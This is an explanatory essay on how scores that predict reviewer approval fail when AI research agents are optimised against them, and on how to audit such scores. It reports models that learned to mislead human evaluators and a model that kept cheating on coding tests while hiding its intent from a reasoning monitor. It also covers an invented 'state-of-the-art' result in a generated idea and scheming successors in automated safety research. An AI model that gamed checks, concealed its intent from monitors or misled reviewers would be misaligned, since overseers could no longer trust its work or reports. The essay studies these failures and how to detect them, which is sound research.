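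Suppose a report's score is its quality plus noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average report has a quality of 0. The best-scoring of 100 reports will then score about 3.5 on average, but its quality will be only about 1.8, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. Selecting on a score without noise would have yielded a quality of about 2.5. Still, 1.8 is far better than 0, and picking the best-scoring of 1,000 reports would raise it to about 2.3.

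Under these assumptions, a higher score never means lower expected quality, so stronger selection always helps. The spectacular errors violate the assumption that noise is unrelated to quality, because the largest overestimates are all for wrong reports.

These two effects are usually called regressional Goodhart, for disappointment caused by noise, and extremal Goodhart, for a score that becomes unreliable on unusual outputs. Both names come from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A score can also reward something that merely accompanies good work. If careful reports tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then yields longer reports that are no more careful.

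### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Real scores turn out to have both problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as an instruction-following language model is optimised harder and harder for a high score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and called its scores gold. They had this model choose the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models while recording its gold score.

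They used best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which compares the two distributions of answers. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed these curves:

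$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

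Noise alone can't produce that fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the small reward model was trained on. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Collecting fresh judgements during training looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer moves the model the same distance in $k$ stages and trains a new reward model at each stage, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. They derived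 this from the fitted curve and didn't test it.

The gold model both supplied the labels and defined success, so the experiment shows how predicted approval diverges from actual approval, but not how actual approval diverges from correctness. A developer could stop optimising exactly at the peak of human approval and already be well past the peak of correctness. Gao and colleagues recognise this gap as their main limitation.

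*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. A developer should therefore expect a peak but can't calculate in advance where it will be.

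### Higher approval without higher correctness

Testing the other link requires real evaluators and tasks with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both to compare language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on predicted approval. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems.

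For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three to five other people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. For each programming problem, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write tests and run it. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

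The 35 evaluators for the questions were native English speakers with experience of such work, and the ten for the programs were students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences.

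| | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In one of them, the evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on questions with only two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

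The last row gives a fair comparison because it covers only the problems that both versions got wrong. On programs, the evaluators' specificity (the share of wrong answers they rejected) fell from about 70% to 52%. Comparing two agents by their approval rates works if reviewers make errors at the same rate for both, and here training made those rates unequal.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, but a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. By the usual standards the reward predicted approval very well, yet training on it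 produced wrong programs that looked right.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the harm wasn't confined to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, so it is unlikely that the training procedure was simply broken.

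The study used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and gave evaluators only minutes. It doesn't show how experts with a whole day would do. Stronger models might be better able to do the task properly, and so gain less from only looking correct, but their mistakes might also be harder to see.

The effect is worrying for research because the usual remedy is to read a few examples. Doing so quickly exposes a model that has learnt to write gibberish for a high score, but Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model like theirs can be misled, just as the evaluators were.

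### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A model can also learn to hide what an evaluator would object to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning, so they had a second model read the reasoning and penalise the first whenever such a plan appeared. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought it had improved. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning.

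The penalty wasn't a prediction of anyone's approval, but a reviewer's score could easily have the same effect. If reviewers mark a report down for disclosing that half of the runs failed, training on their predicted scores favours reports that omit the failures. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test were poor at noticing omissions, so leaving the failures out might well raise the score.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, give a simple model of why anyone judged mostly on appearances would drift this way. A researcher splits one unit of effort between getting things right, $e$, and looking good, $1-e$. If reviewers really check a share $q$ of the work, the researcher's expected score is

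$$f(e) + (1-q)\,\gamma\,(1-e)$$

where $f$ is the return on getting things right, with diminishing gains, and $\gamma$ is the return on looking good. The best choice satisfies $f'(e) = (1-q)\gamma$. If $(1-q)\gamma$ is at least as large as $f'(0)$, the best choice is to put no effort at all into being right.

For example, if $f(e) = 2e - e^2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the researcher spends 22% of the effort on being right when reviewers check 2% of the work, as the developer with 1,000 reports does, and 60% when reviewers check half. Nobody has measured $f$ or $\gamma$ for real research, so only the direction of this change is meaningful. The model also leaves out that human researchers care about being right for its own sake, a motive that training on a score does not provide.

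The same paper derives how closely scores track the truth. If $r$ is the variance of reviewers' errors on unchecked work divided by the variance in the work's true value, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-q)^2\,r}}$$

This formula treats every score as a blend of a check and an impression. If reviewers instead check some papers and not others, $(1-q)$ should replace $(1-q)^2$, which lowers the correlation. With $r = 1$ and half the papers checked, the correlation is 0.82 rather than 0.89.

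In either version, the condition for abandoning all effort to be right doesn't depend on $r$. Scores can therefore track the truth closely even when the incentive is to ignore it entirely. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's good record is a poor reason to train AI on its scores, and that AI should check claims instead of predicting what reviewers will think of them. The first conclusion follows from their model as long as something will be optimised against the scores. It is less of a concern for a developer who only uses the scores to decide which reports to open first.

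### Research systems that optimise predicted judgements

Several research systems already select or train for a predicted judgement. Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Gu and colleagues did the same in TIGER with a model of one researcher's taste. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the results of attempted experiments. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI reviewer to guide the revision of real papers, most of which a conference had rejected.

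| System | What the score predicts | Main result | Judge of the result | Check of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Thinker | Citations | Judges preferred its ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time | Three language models | None |
| TIGER | One researcher's ratings | Two PhD researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 pairs | The researchers whose ratings trained it | None |
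| HARPA | Whether an experiment will run as planned | 20 successful runs out of 40, against 11 out of 40 for a rival system | The agent that ran the experiments | Whether the run was faithful to the plan |
| AppliedScientist | A reviewer's rating | The average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53 | Two AI reviewers | None |

A proposal has no results yet, so the nearest thing to correctness is whether the idea works when somebody tries it. Neither of the first two teams tried its ideas, and both acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. This matters because Si and colleagues found that experts rated ideas considerably lower after researchers had carried them out, especially AI-generated ideas.

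### Scientific Thinker

Scientific Thinker proposes several ideas in response to a published paper. The citation judge compares every pair of them. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so some idea is always rewarded, even if all of them are bad.

Tong and colleagues make a reasonable case that the gains are real. The language models that judged the final ideas were different from the one that supplied the reward, and the advantage held for papers published after the training period. Their judge also transfers well. The larger version, trained only on citations, picks the paper with the better ICLR review scores 88.5% of the time, and it still beats its untrained counterpart when both papers in a pair are by the same author.

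But that evidence concerns finished papers by people, not ideas optimized for the judge's approval. As a control, they also trained another copy of Scientific Thinker against an ordinary language model that had not been trained to predict citations. This model got 58% of the citation pairs right, compared with 77% for the trained judge of the same size, yet the resulting ideas still beat the original model's 73% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing for a language model's approval, and only the last 8.5 points came from training the judge on citations.

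In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a similar system and had three language models judge whether each idea was impactful compared with a real one. By majority vote, training raised the share of ideas judged impactful from 31% to 52%. The trained model scored best with all three judges, but GPT-4.1 rated 82% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20%.

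The paper prints an example from before and after training, on detecting fake faces. The later version claims that the proposed method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had built or run it. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a fabricated result is the kind of thing that impresses a judge who sees only text. Kale and colleagues attribute the idea's success to its technical detail, but they list the reliance on language-model judges as a limitation.

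### TIGER

Gu and colleagues anticipated this problem. Before TIGER's reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty. A separate quality judge deducts points for faults such as presenting expected outcomes as established results. The system also penalises ideas that are too long.

They then removed these safeguards one at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose preferences this version of TIGER had learnt, compare the results. It preferred the full system's results to those produced without neutral rewriting in 45 of 76 pairs (59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 70%). That suggests rewriting helps, but the interval includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

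The quality judge made a far bigger difference. Terra preferred the full system to the version without the judge in 69 of 76 pairs. Both versions had trained on predictions of Terra's approval, so the predictions alone were a poor guide even to what Terra would like. This is, or is close to, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The comparison doesn't show whether the version without the judge was also worse than the model before training.

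The strongest evidence that TIGER's gains are real comes from the two PhD researchers, who compared ideas without knowing which system had written them. They preferred TIGER's in 19 of 30 pairs and 17 of 30, which is encouraging but consistent with chance. Even a decisive result would have shown only that TIGER gives researchers ideas they like, which is its stated purpose and may be enough for a researcher who wants suggestions. Neutral rewriting makes it harder to win a predicted judgement through style, but it doesn't test whether the idea would work.

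### HARPA

HARPA comes closest to measuring correctness, because its scorer learnt from experiments. Vasu and colleagues generated 1,222 proposals and had an automated agent called CodeScientist attempt each one five times. About 29% succeeded, 52% failed, and the rest were uncertain. A model trained on these outcomes told successes from failures 81% of the time, up from 52% before training.

Success here means that the agent carried out the experiment faithfully and without errors. A faithful experiment that refutes its hypothesis counts as a success, which is sensible because a clear negative result is good research. But the label doesn't show whether the conclusion is right. It also comes from the agent's own summary of its work, which may be too generous, as agents' claims often were in *RECLAIM*.

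HARPA's proposals led to 20 successful runs, against 11 for an earlier system's. This result compares the two systems' ways of writing proposals, and HARPA's takes the agent's abilities into account. It isn't evidence about the scorer, because Vasu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the scorer selects the proposals or trains the generator. They argue that the gain is real because experts also rated HARPA's proposals as more feasible, by 0.78 points out of 10.

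If somebody trained on this score, the likely failure would be dull proposals, because the safest way to propose an experiment that runs without errors is to propose an easy one. The scorer offers little protection against this, since it agreed with a stronger model about which of two proposals was more interesting only 55% of the time. A developer may still prefer this risk to that of convincing errors, which are by definition hard to notice, because people can easily see when an experiment is trivial.

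### AppliedScientist

AppliedScientist, the most ambitious of the four, started with 30 ICLR submissions, of which 25 had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. All had public code that runs on a single GPU. In each of five rounds, the system edits the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the paper. An AI reviewer then reads the new version without seeing the old one, and its comments guide the next round.

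Part of the rise from 5.37 to 6.53 comes from selection, because 6.53 is the average score of each paper's best revision. If an AI reviewer's repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing the highest of five would add about 0.6 points even if the paper had not improved. Scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revision, also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15. That comparison also uses the best revisions, so some of the gain may be luck.

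Vats and colleagues argue that these are nevertheless "genuine gains in paper quality". Average scores rose steadily from round to round, which wouldn't happen if the gains came only from picking scores that were high by chance. Papers improved much less when the system revised them with a fixed prompt and no reviewer comments. By their count, the system also resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning novelty or significance. A reviewer that rewarded only polish might have dropped the complaints about novelty too.

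This is a better case than a rising score alone, and adding a missing baseline usually strengthens a paper's evidence. But both reviewers read only the manuscript, not the code or logs, so they could miss a bug in an added experiment or a revision that reported only the seeds that worked. The second reviewer is independent of the revision process but may share the first reviewer's blind spots. The Stanford reviewer missed most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting a paper with a language model is enough to raise its AI review scores, even without new results.

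An independent agent could run the missing check by trying to reproduce one central result from every original paper and every final revision. At *RECLAIM*'s price of $12.21 per attempt, this would cost about $730, less than the $1,950 spent revising the 30 papers (about $65 each). A higher reproduction rate among the revised papers would be evidence of better research. If the scores rose but the reproduction rate didn't, the developer would know to stop training or revising for that score.

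## Auditing the measure after it is in use

A developer that starts to rely on a score usually stops collecting the evidence that would show if the score failed. During validation, staff check reports with both high and low scores. Afterwards, they release the high-scoring reports unchecked and discard the rest, so nobody finds out which reports in either group were correct. Drug regulators can require a confirmatory trial after approving a drug on a surrogate endpoint, but a developer has to arrange its own checks.

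### Missing outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that doctors have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. In a typical example, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose prostate-specific antigen level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

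If doctors verify only positive results, a test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. When reviewers evaluate research, approval is the positive result. In the earlier example, 60% of the agent's reports are correct. Out of 1,000 reports, reviewers approve 540 correct ones and 80 incorrect ones, and reject 60 correct ones and 320 incorrect ones. A developer who checks only approved reports misses the 60 correct reports that reviewers rejected, so sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. The developer also misses the 320 incorrect reports that reviewers rejected, so specificity appears to be 0% instead of 80%.

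The remedy is to audit random samples of both approved and rejected reports. Suppose staff spend their 20 weekly checks on 15 approved reports and 5 rejected ones. After 20 weeks they will have found about 39 wrong reports among 300 approved ones, and about 16 correct reports among 100 rejected ones. They checked a smaller share of the rejected reports, so they have to scale each group up to its real size:

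$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{620 \times \frac{261}{300}}{620 \times \frac{261}{300} + 380 \times \frac{16}{100}} \approx 90\%$$

Without the weights, the estimate would be 94%. But weighting can't make an estimate from a very small sample reliable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found this problem for tests with few false negatives. If staff had checked only five of the 380 rejected reports, finding one correct report instead of none would have raised the estimated number of correct reports among the 380 from zero to 76.

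### Why checking doubtful cases isn't enough

A check is most likely to change the decision when a report's score is middling. But a developer who checks only those reports won't find problems among the reports it accepts with confidence, including the spectacular errors that outscore every ordinary report.

Schultzberg proves a version of this for decisions about changes. In his customer-support example, the developer tests only the changes with middling effects on the score. The share of adopted changes that don't help could be anything from 0% to 100% without altering the results of those tests.

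He also simulated the kind of break that optimising for the score could cause. From the seventh period on, each point of true gain in the score beyond 2 points lowered the expected outcome by 0.08 points. The developer kept adopting about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those didn't help, although the promised maximum was 10%. A statistical monitor on the tests of middling changes raised an alarm in only 1.7% of runs. When the developer also tested a random 40% of the changes it was about to adopt, the same kind of monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods.

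Schultzberg does not settle which audit rate is best. A developer who adopts only a few changes needs a high rate, since the audited results would otherwise accumulate too slowly. Staff can rerun the reports after a change is live, so the audit needn't delay it.

Some teams review only the cases where a model and a person disagree. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the two label each sampled conversation independently, and another reviewer decides when their labels differ. This saves effort, but any mistake that the model and the person share is recorded as correct. A developer who uses this method for research should fully check some of the agreed cases too.

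### An audit at Netflix

Each week in experiments at Netflix, a language model judged hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why the service was recommending a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the company's audit of this judge in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. At least three people rated each of about 300 explanations a week, including some that the judge had passed at once, some it had passed after revision, and some it had rejected for good.

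Staff treated the majority verdict as the truth and measured the judge and each rater against it. The judge would trigger an alert if it fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater. A difficult week lowers the raters' results too, so the threshold adjusts for cases that people also find hard. But a standard deviation from three raters is very rough, and the more their results vary, the worse the judge can be without triggering an alert. The judge needs 86% to avoid an alert if the raters match the majority 92%, 90% and 88% of the time, but only about 59% if they match it 95%, 90% and 70% of the time.

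No alert occurred during a five-week test on tens of millions of members. The people reading the samples still noticed problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as explanations that met every criterion but were confusing. This is a good reason for auditors to note anything odd as well as give a verdict.

Netflix could treat majority opinion as the truth because viewers can judge a one-sentence explanation by reading it. For research, majority opinion would only measure approval again, so auditors have to examine the code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test on a balanced set of sound and flawed AI research, in which audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits included records of the work.

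The scoring model shouldn't have access to the audit's evidence. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for known software bugs. Of the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, as intended, only 28.8% also met a hidden standard, which required them to pass after the real fix and keep failing after an unrelated change. Giving a judge model a test's result on the faulty code raised its AUC for predicting the hidden result by 0.103. A developer who leaked such information to the scoring model would overestimate how much the model could infer from a report alone.

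### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan turn the audit into a routine with a pass mark. A cheap model scores every output, and a trusted but expensive evaluator labels a small random sample from one system. The developer fits a curve $f$ that converts each score $S$ into the label $Y$ it implies. In the simplest version, the only constraint is that a higher score never implies a lower label. For each new system, the developer converts the scores with the same curve, has the evaluator label a few outputs, and tests whether the average error is still zero:

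$$\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(S_i)\big)$$

If the curve implies that 80% of a new agent's reports are correct and staff find that 70% are, the average error is −0.10. The developer then recalibrates with labels from that agent or stops quoting its accuracy.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this in December 2025 on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately poor answers. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the scores and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the labels. The curve fitted to the first system also fit the next three. It overrated the deliberately poor system by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that system still ranked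 last.

Calibration improved the quality estimates much more than the ranking. Confidence intervals built from raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Raw scores ordered 91% of system pairs correctly, and calibration that also accounted for answer length raised this to 94%.

The main limitation is that the "truth" was another model's score. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both give confident prose higher scores, the average error can be zero for a system that is confidently wrong. The flagged system was also easy to catch because, unlike an agent trained for approval, it wasn't optimized to look good. In a smaller experiment that used unit tests of computer programs as the truth, the calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high when GPT-4o mini judged its own programs. This is better evidence that the method can detect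 a judge's inflated scores.

The curve also depends on how common good outputs were in the sample used to fit it, so a test can fail even when the judge treats the new system no differently. In one experiment, positive cases made up 30% of the calibration sample but 51% of the test data, and the estimates came out 14 points too low. Estimates corrected with sensitivity and specificity were almost unaffected. A developer whose agent improves may therefore fail the test, and should compare the judge's error rates on the old and new systems before concluding that the score is at fault.

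### How many reports to audit

An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If a share $p$ of approved reports is wrong, the chance that $n$ random ones are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 reports, this chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

Finding no errors in 300 audited reports bounds the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut $3/n$ for this bound when the sample is larger than 30, and warns that the result depends on how thoroughly people looked. If auditors catch only 60% of wrong reports, the same 300 clean checks allow an error rate of up to 1.7%. Finding one error among the 300 would raise the original 1% bound to about 1.6%.

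Comparing two systems takes more work. In the earlier example, 2.9% of the old agent's approved reports were wrong, against 12.9% of the new agent's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.029 \times 0.971 + 0.129 \times 0.871)}{(0.129-0.029)^2} \approx 110$$

audited reports per system. The old agent's sample would contain only about three errors, and a more cautious formula for such small counts gives about 130. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Telling 2.9% from 4.9% would take nearly 1,500 reports per system.

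A developer who tests for a problem every week will eventually get a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the developer will tolerate an error rate of 3% among approved reports. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 4.88 for every wrong report, and multiplies it by 0.88 for every correct one. At an error rate of 3% these bets break even on average:

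$$0.03 \times 4.88 + 0.97 \times 0.88 = 1$$

If the rate stays at or below 3%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it. If the rate is 12.9%, the stake reaches 20 after about 40 audits on average, which takes less than three weeks at 15 audits a week. Comparing one agent with a fixed limit is quicker than comparing two agents with each other.

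### Passing with a small sample

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. That is more than enough to detect an error of −0.31, but most failures will be smaller. Suppose the curve overrates a new agent by 5 points, about 80% of the agent's reports are correct, and the score barely predicts which ones. The test will then miss the problem 86% of the time with 50 labels and 58% of the time with 200. About 500 labels are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

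A score that has become useless can still pass the test, even with a large sample. Suppose the curve implies that 90% of reports in the higher-scoring half are correct and 70% in the lower-scoring half. If the real figure is now 80% in both halves, the average error is zero, although the score no longer separates correct reports from incorrect ones. Landesberg and Narayan call their test necessary but not sufficient, and suggest repeating it within ten bands of the score, which requires enough labels in each band.

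A problem can also affect only one kind of task. When Li simulated a mild decline in quality on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but separate monitors for each topic did with the same budget.

### Signs that the surrogate has broken

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation that the developer should rule out before acting.

| Sign | Link in doubt | Rival explanation | Response if the sign is real |
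|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise among approved reports | Either link | The agent makes more errors, and reviewers catch the same share as before | Recalibrate, and stop unchecked release if errors exceed the agreed limit |
| The highest scores are no more reliable than slightly lower ones, or less so | Usually approval to correctness | Too few audits at the top | Narrow the use: stop choosing between top scores, and check them if they are less reliable |
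| Scores rise but replication doesn't | Either link | The scoring model changed, or the experiments got harder | Stop selecting, training or comparing versions by the score |
| Longer human review overturns approvals | Predicted approval to considered approval | Reviewers disagree with each other or apply other standards | Recalibrate against the longer review, or limit the score to choosing what to read first |

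When errors rise, the developer can find the cause by asking human evaluators to do an ordinary review of the incorrect reports that the model predicted they would approve. If the evaluators reject the reports, the model is predicting approval badly. If they approve them, their approval is a poor measure of correctness.

The share of approved reports that are wrong can rise when the agent is right less often, even if the score is no less accurate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 2.9% of approved reports are wrong if the agent is right 65% of the time, and 7.7% if it is right 40% of the time. Audits of rejected reports help tell a decline in the agent from a decline in the score, because they show whether sensitivity and specificity have changed.

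*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found such a rise among published papers. GPT-5 checked 2,500 papers from two conferences and a journal for objective mistakes. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, but the rise remained when the team repeated the analysis on the first ten pages only. The checker could also have caused the rise by raising more false alarms on recent papers. People confirmed 83% of a sample of its findings, but that figure pools all the years, so it can't rule this out. The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, so a developer who copies the method should count only serious errors.

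The top of the score range deserves extra audits because few reports are there. Tang and colleagues report that only two of the 95 FARS papers with at least two reviews averaged a rating of 6. A fitted curve can look flat at the top merely because it has no labels there. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, mostly among the weakest. A working score should produce this pattern, but here it is partly circular because the flags and ratings came from the same reviews, and a reviewer who notices a problem will usually lower the rating.

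Reports of rising scores are common but rarely include replication data. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that its AI reviewer rates The AI Scientist's papers as approaching the borderline for conference workshops when the system uses newer underlying models. We can't tell from this trend whether the research became more correct without rerunning experiments from each version.

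The scoring model, or judge, may also have changed, since a company can update a model without telling its users. Li keeps a fixed set of outputs with human labels and regularly has the current judge score them again. Because the outputs are fixed, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In 60 runs that replaced one Gemini model with another, this method identified the judge as the cause every time. A shift caused by a stricter scoring prompt was harder to attribute, because it also set off the alarm for changes in the system being scored, but the method still attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

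Longer review can overturn many approvals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. But maintainers also care about things other than correctness, and the agents could not respond to feedback as a human developer would.

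The adjustment for noise matters because reviewers disagree even when the review process is working normally. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee rejected half of the papers that a second committee had accepted. A developer therefore needs to know how often longer review overturned approvals when the score was first validated. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a formal review of the judge when people override more than 15% of its verdicts, and an alert when its results on fixed test cases move by more than 5%. With 20 verdicts a week, a judge whose true override rate is a steady 10% would exceed 15% by chance about one week in eight.

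### Recalibrating, narrowing the use, or stopping

Recalibration is appropriate when a score still separates good reports from bad ones but is too high or too low. Staff label a new random sample, refit the curve and test it on reports left out of the fit. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues planned to have a person approve any retuned judge and to keep the previous version in case the new one was worse. They never needed this procedure during the live test.

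If the score fails only for some reports or some changes, the developer can keep using it for the others. A score that is inaccurate for agents built on a new underlying model may still work for small edits to the old agent's instructions. One that is unreliable for theoretical papers may still be good enough for choosing which experimental papers to open first. The developer should have audit data for the cases where it keeps using the score, since a failure in one area is a reason to doubt the score in similar cases.

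It is right to stop relying on the score when higher scores no longer mean better research, because refitting the rule isn't enough. In Schultzberg's simulation, a developer without audits adopted an average of 59 unhelpful changes after this happened. Adding audit results to the data and refitting the rule cut the average to 31, but the share of adopted changes that didn't help rose to 36%. Returning to testing every change once the alarm sounded cut the average to 23. No rule that relied on the score alone could have brought the share below 21%, about twice the promised limit.

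The developer should set the limits before the audits begin, because a team that depends on a score can easily explain away poor results. When the developer stops using the score, staff also need to recheck the reports and changes accepted since the last audit that gave good evidence the score was working. Audits usually detect a failure some time after it begins, and other work may already rely on the errors that got through.

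## Decisions made before correctness can be known

An audit only works if somebody can find out which reports were correct. When a research agent reports that a developer's next AI system is safe, nobody can find out whether the report is correct before the developer acts on it, because the only direct test is to deploy the system where it could do serious harm and see what it does.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer who automates this research could become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

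### The argument step by step

They consider a plan that works in generations. Today's agents and human researchers study how to make the next agent behave as people intend, then combine their results into an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

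The argument against relying on this plan has four steps:

1. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't observe how a future agent will behave when the stakes are high, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply.
2. Human judgement of some of these tasks is systematically flawed, so approval doesn't indicate correctness.
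3. Agents trained on human approval will therefore make mistakes, and the mistakes that survive will be the ones reviewers miss.
4. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Here, the first sign of one could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that training on human feedback can't achieve this.

### How well each step holds up

Safety assessments involve fuzzy tasks. Researchers can count how often a model lies in a test, but they have to judge what that count implies about a more capable model in an untested situation.

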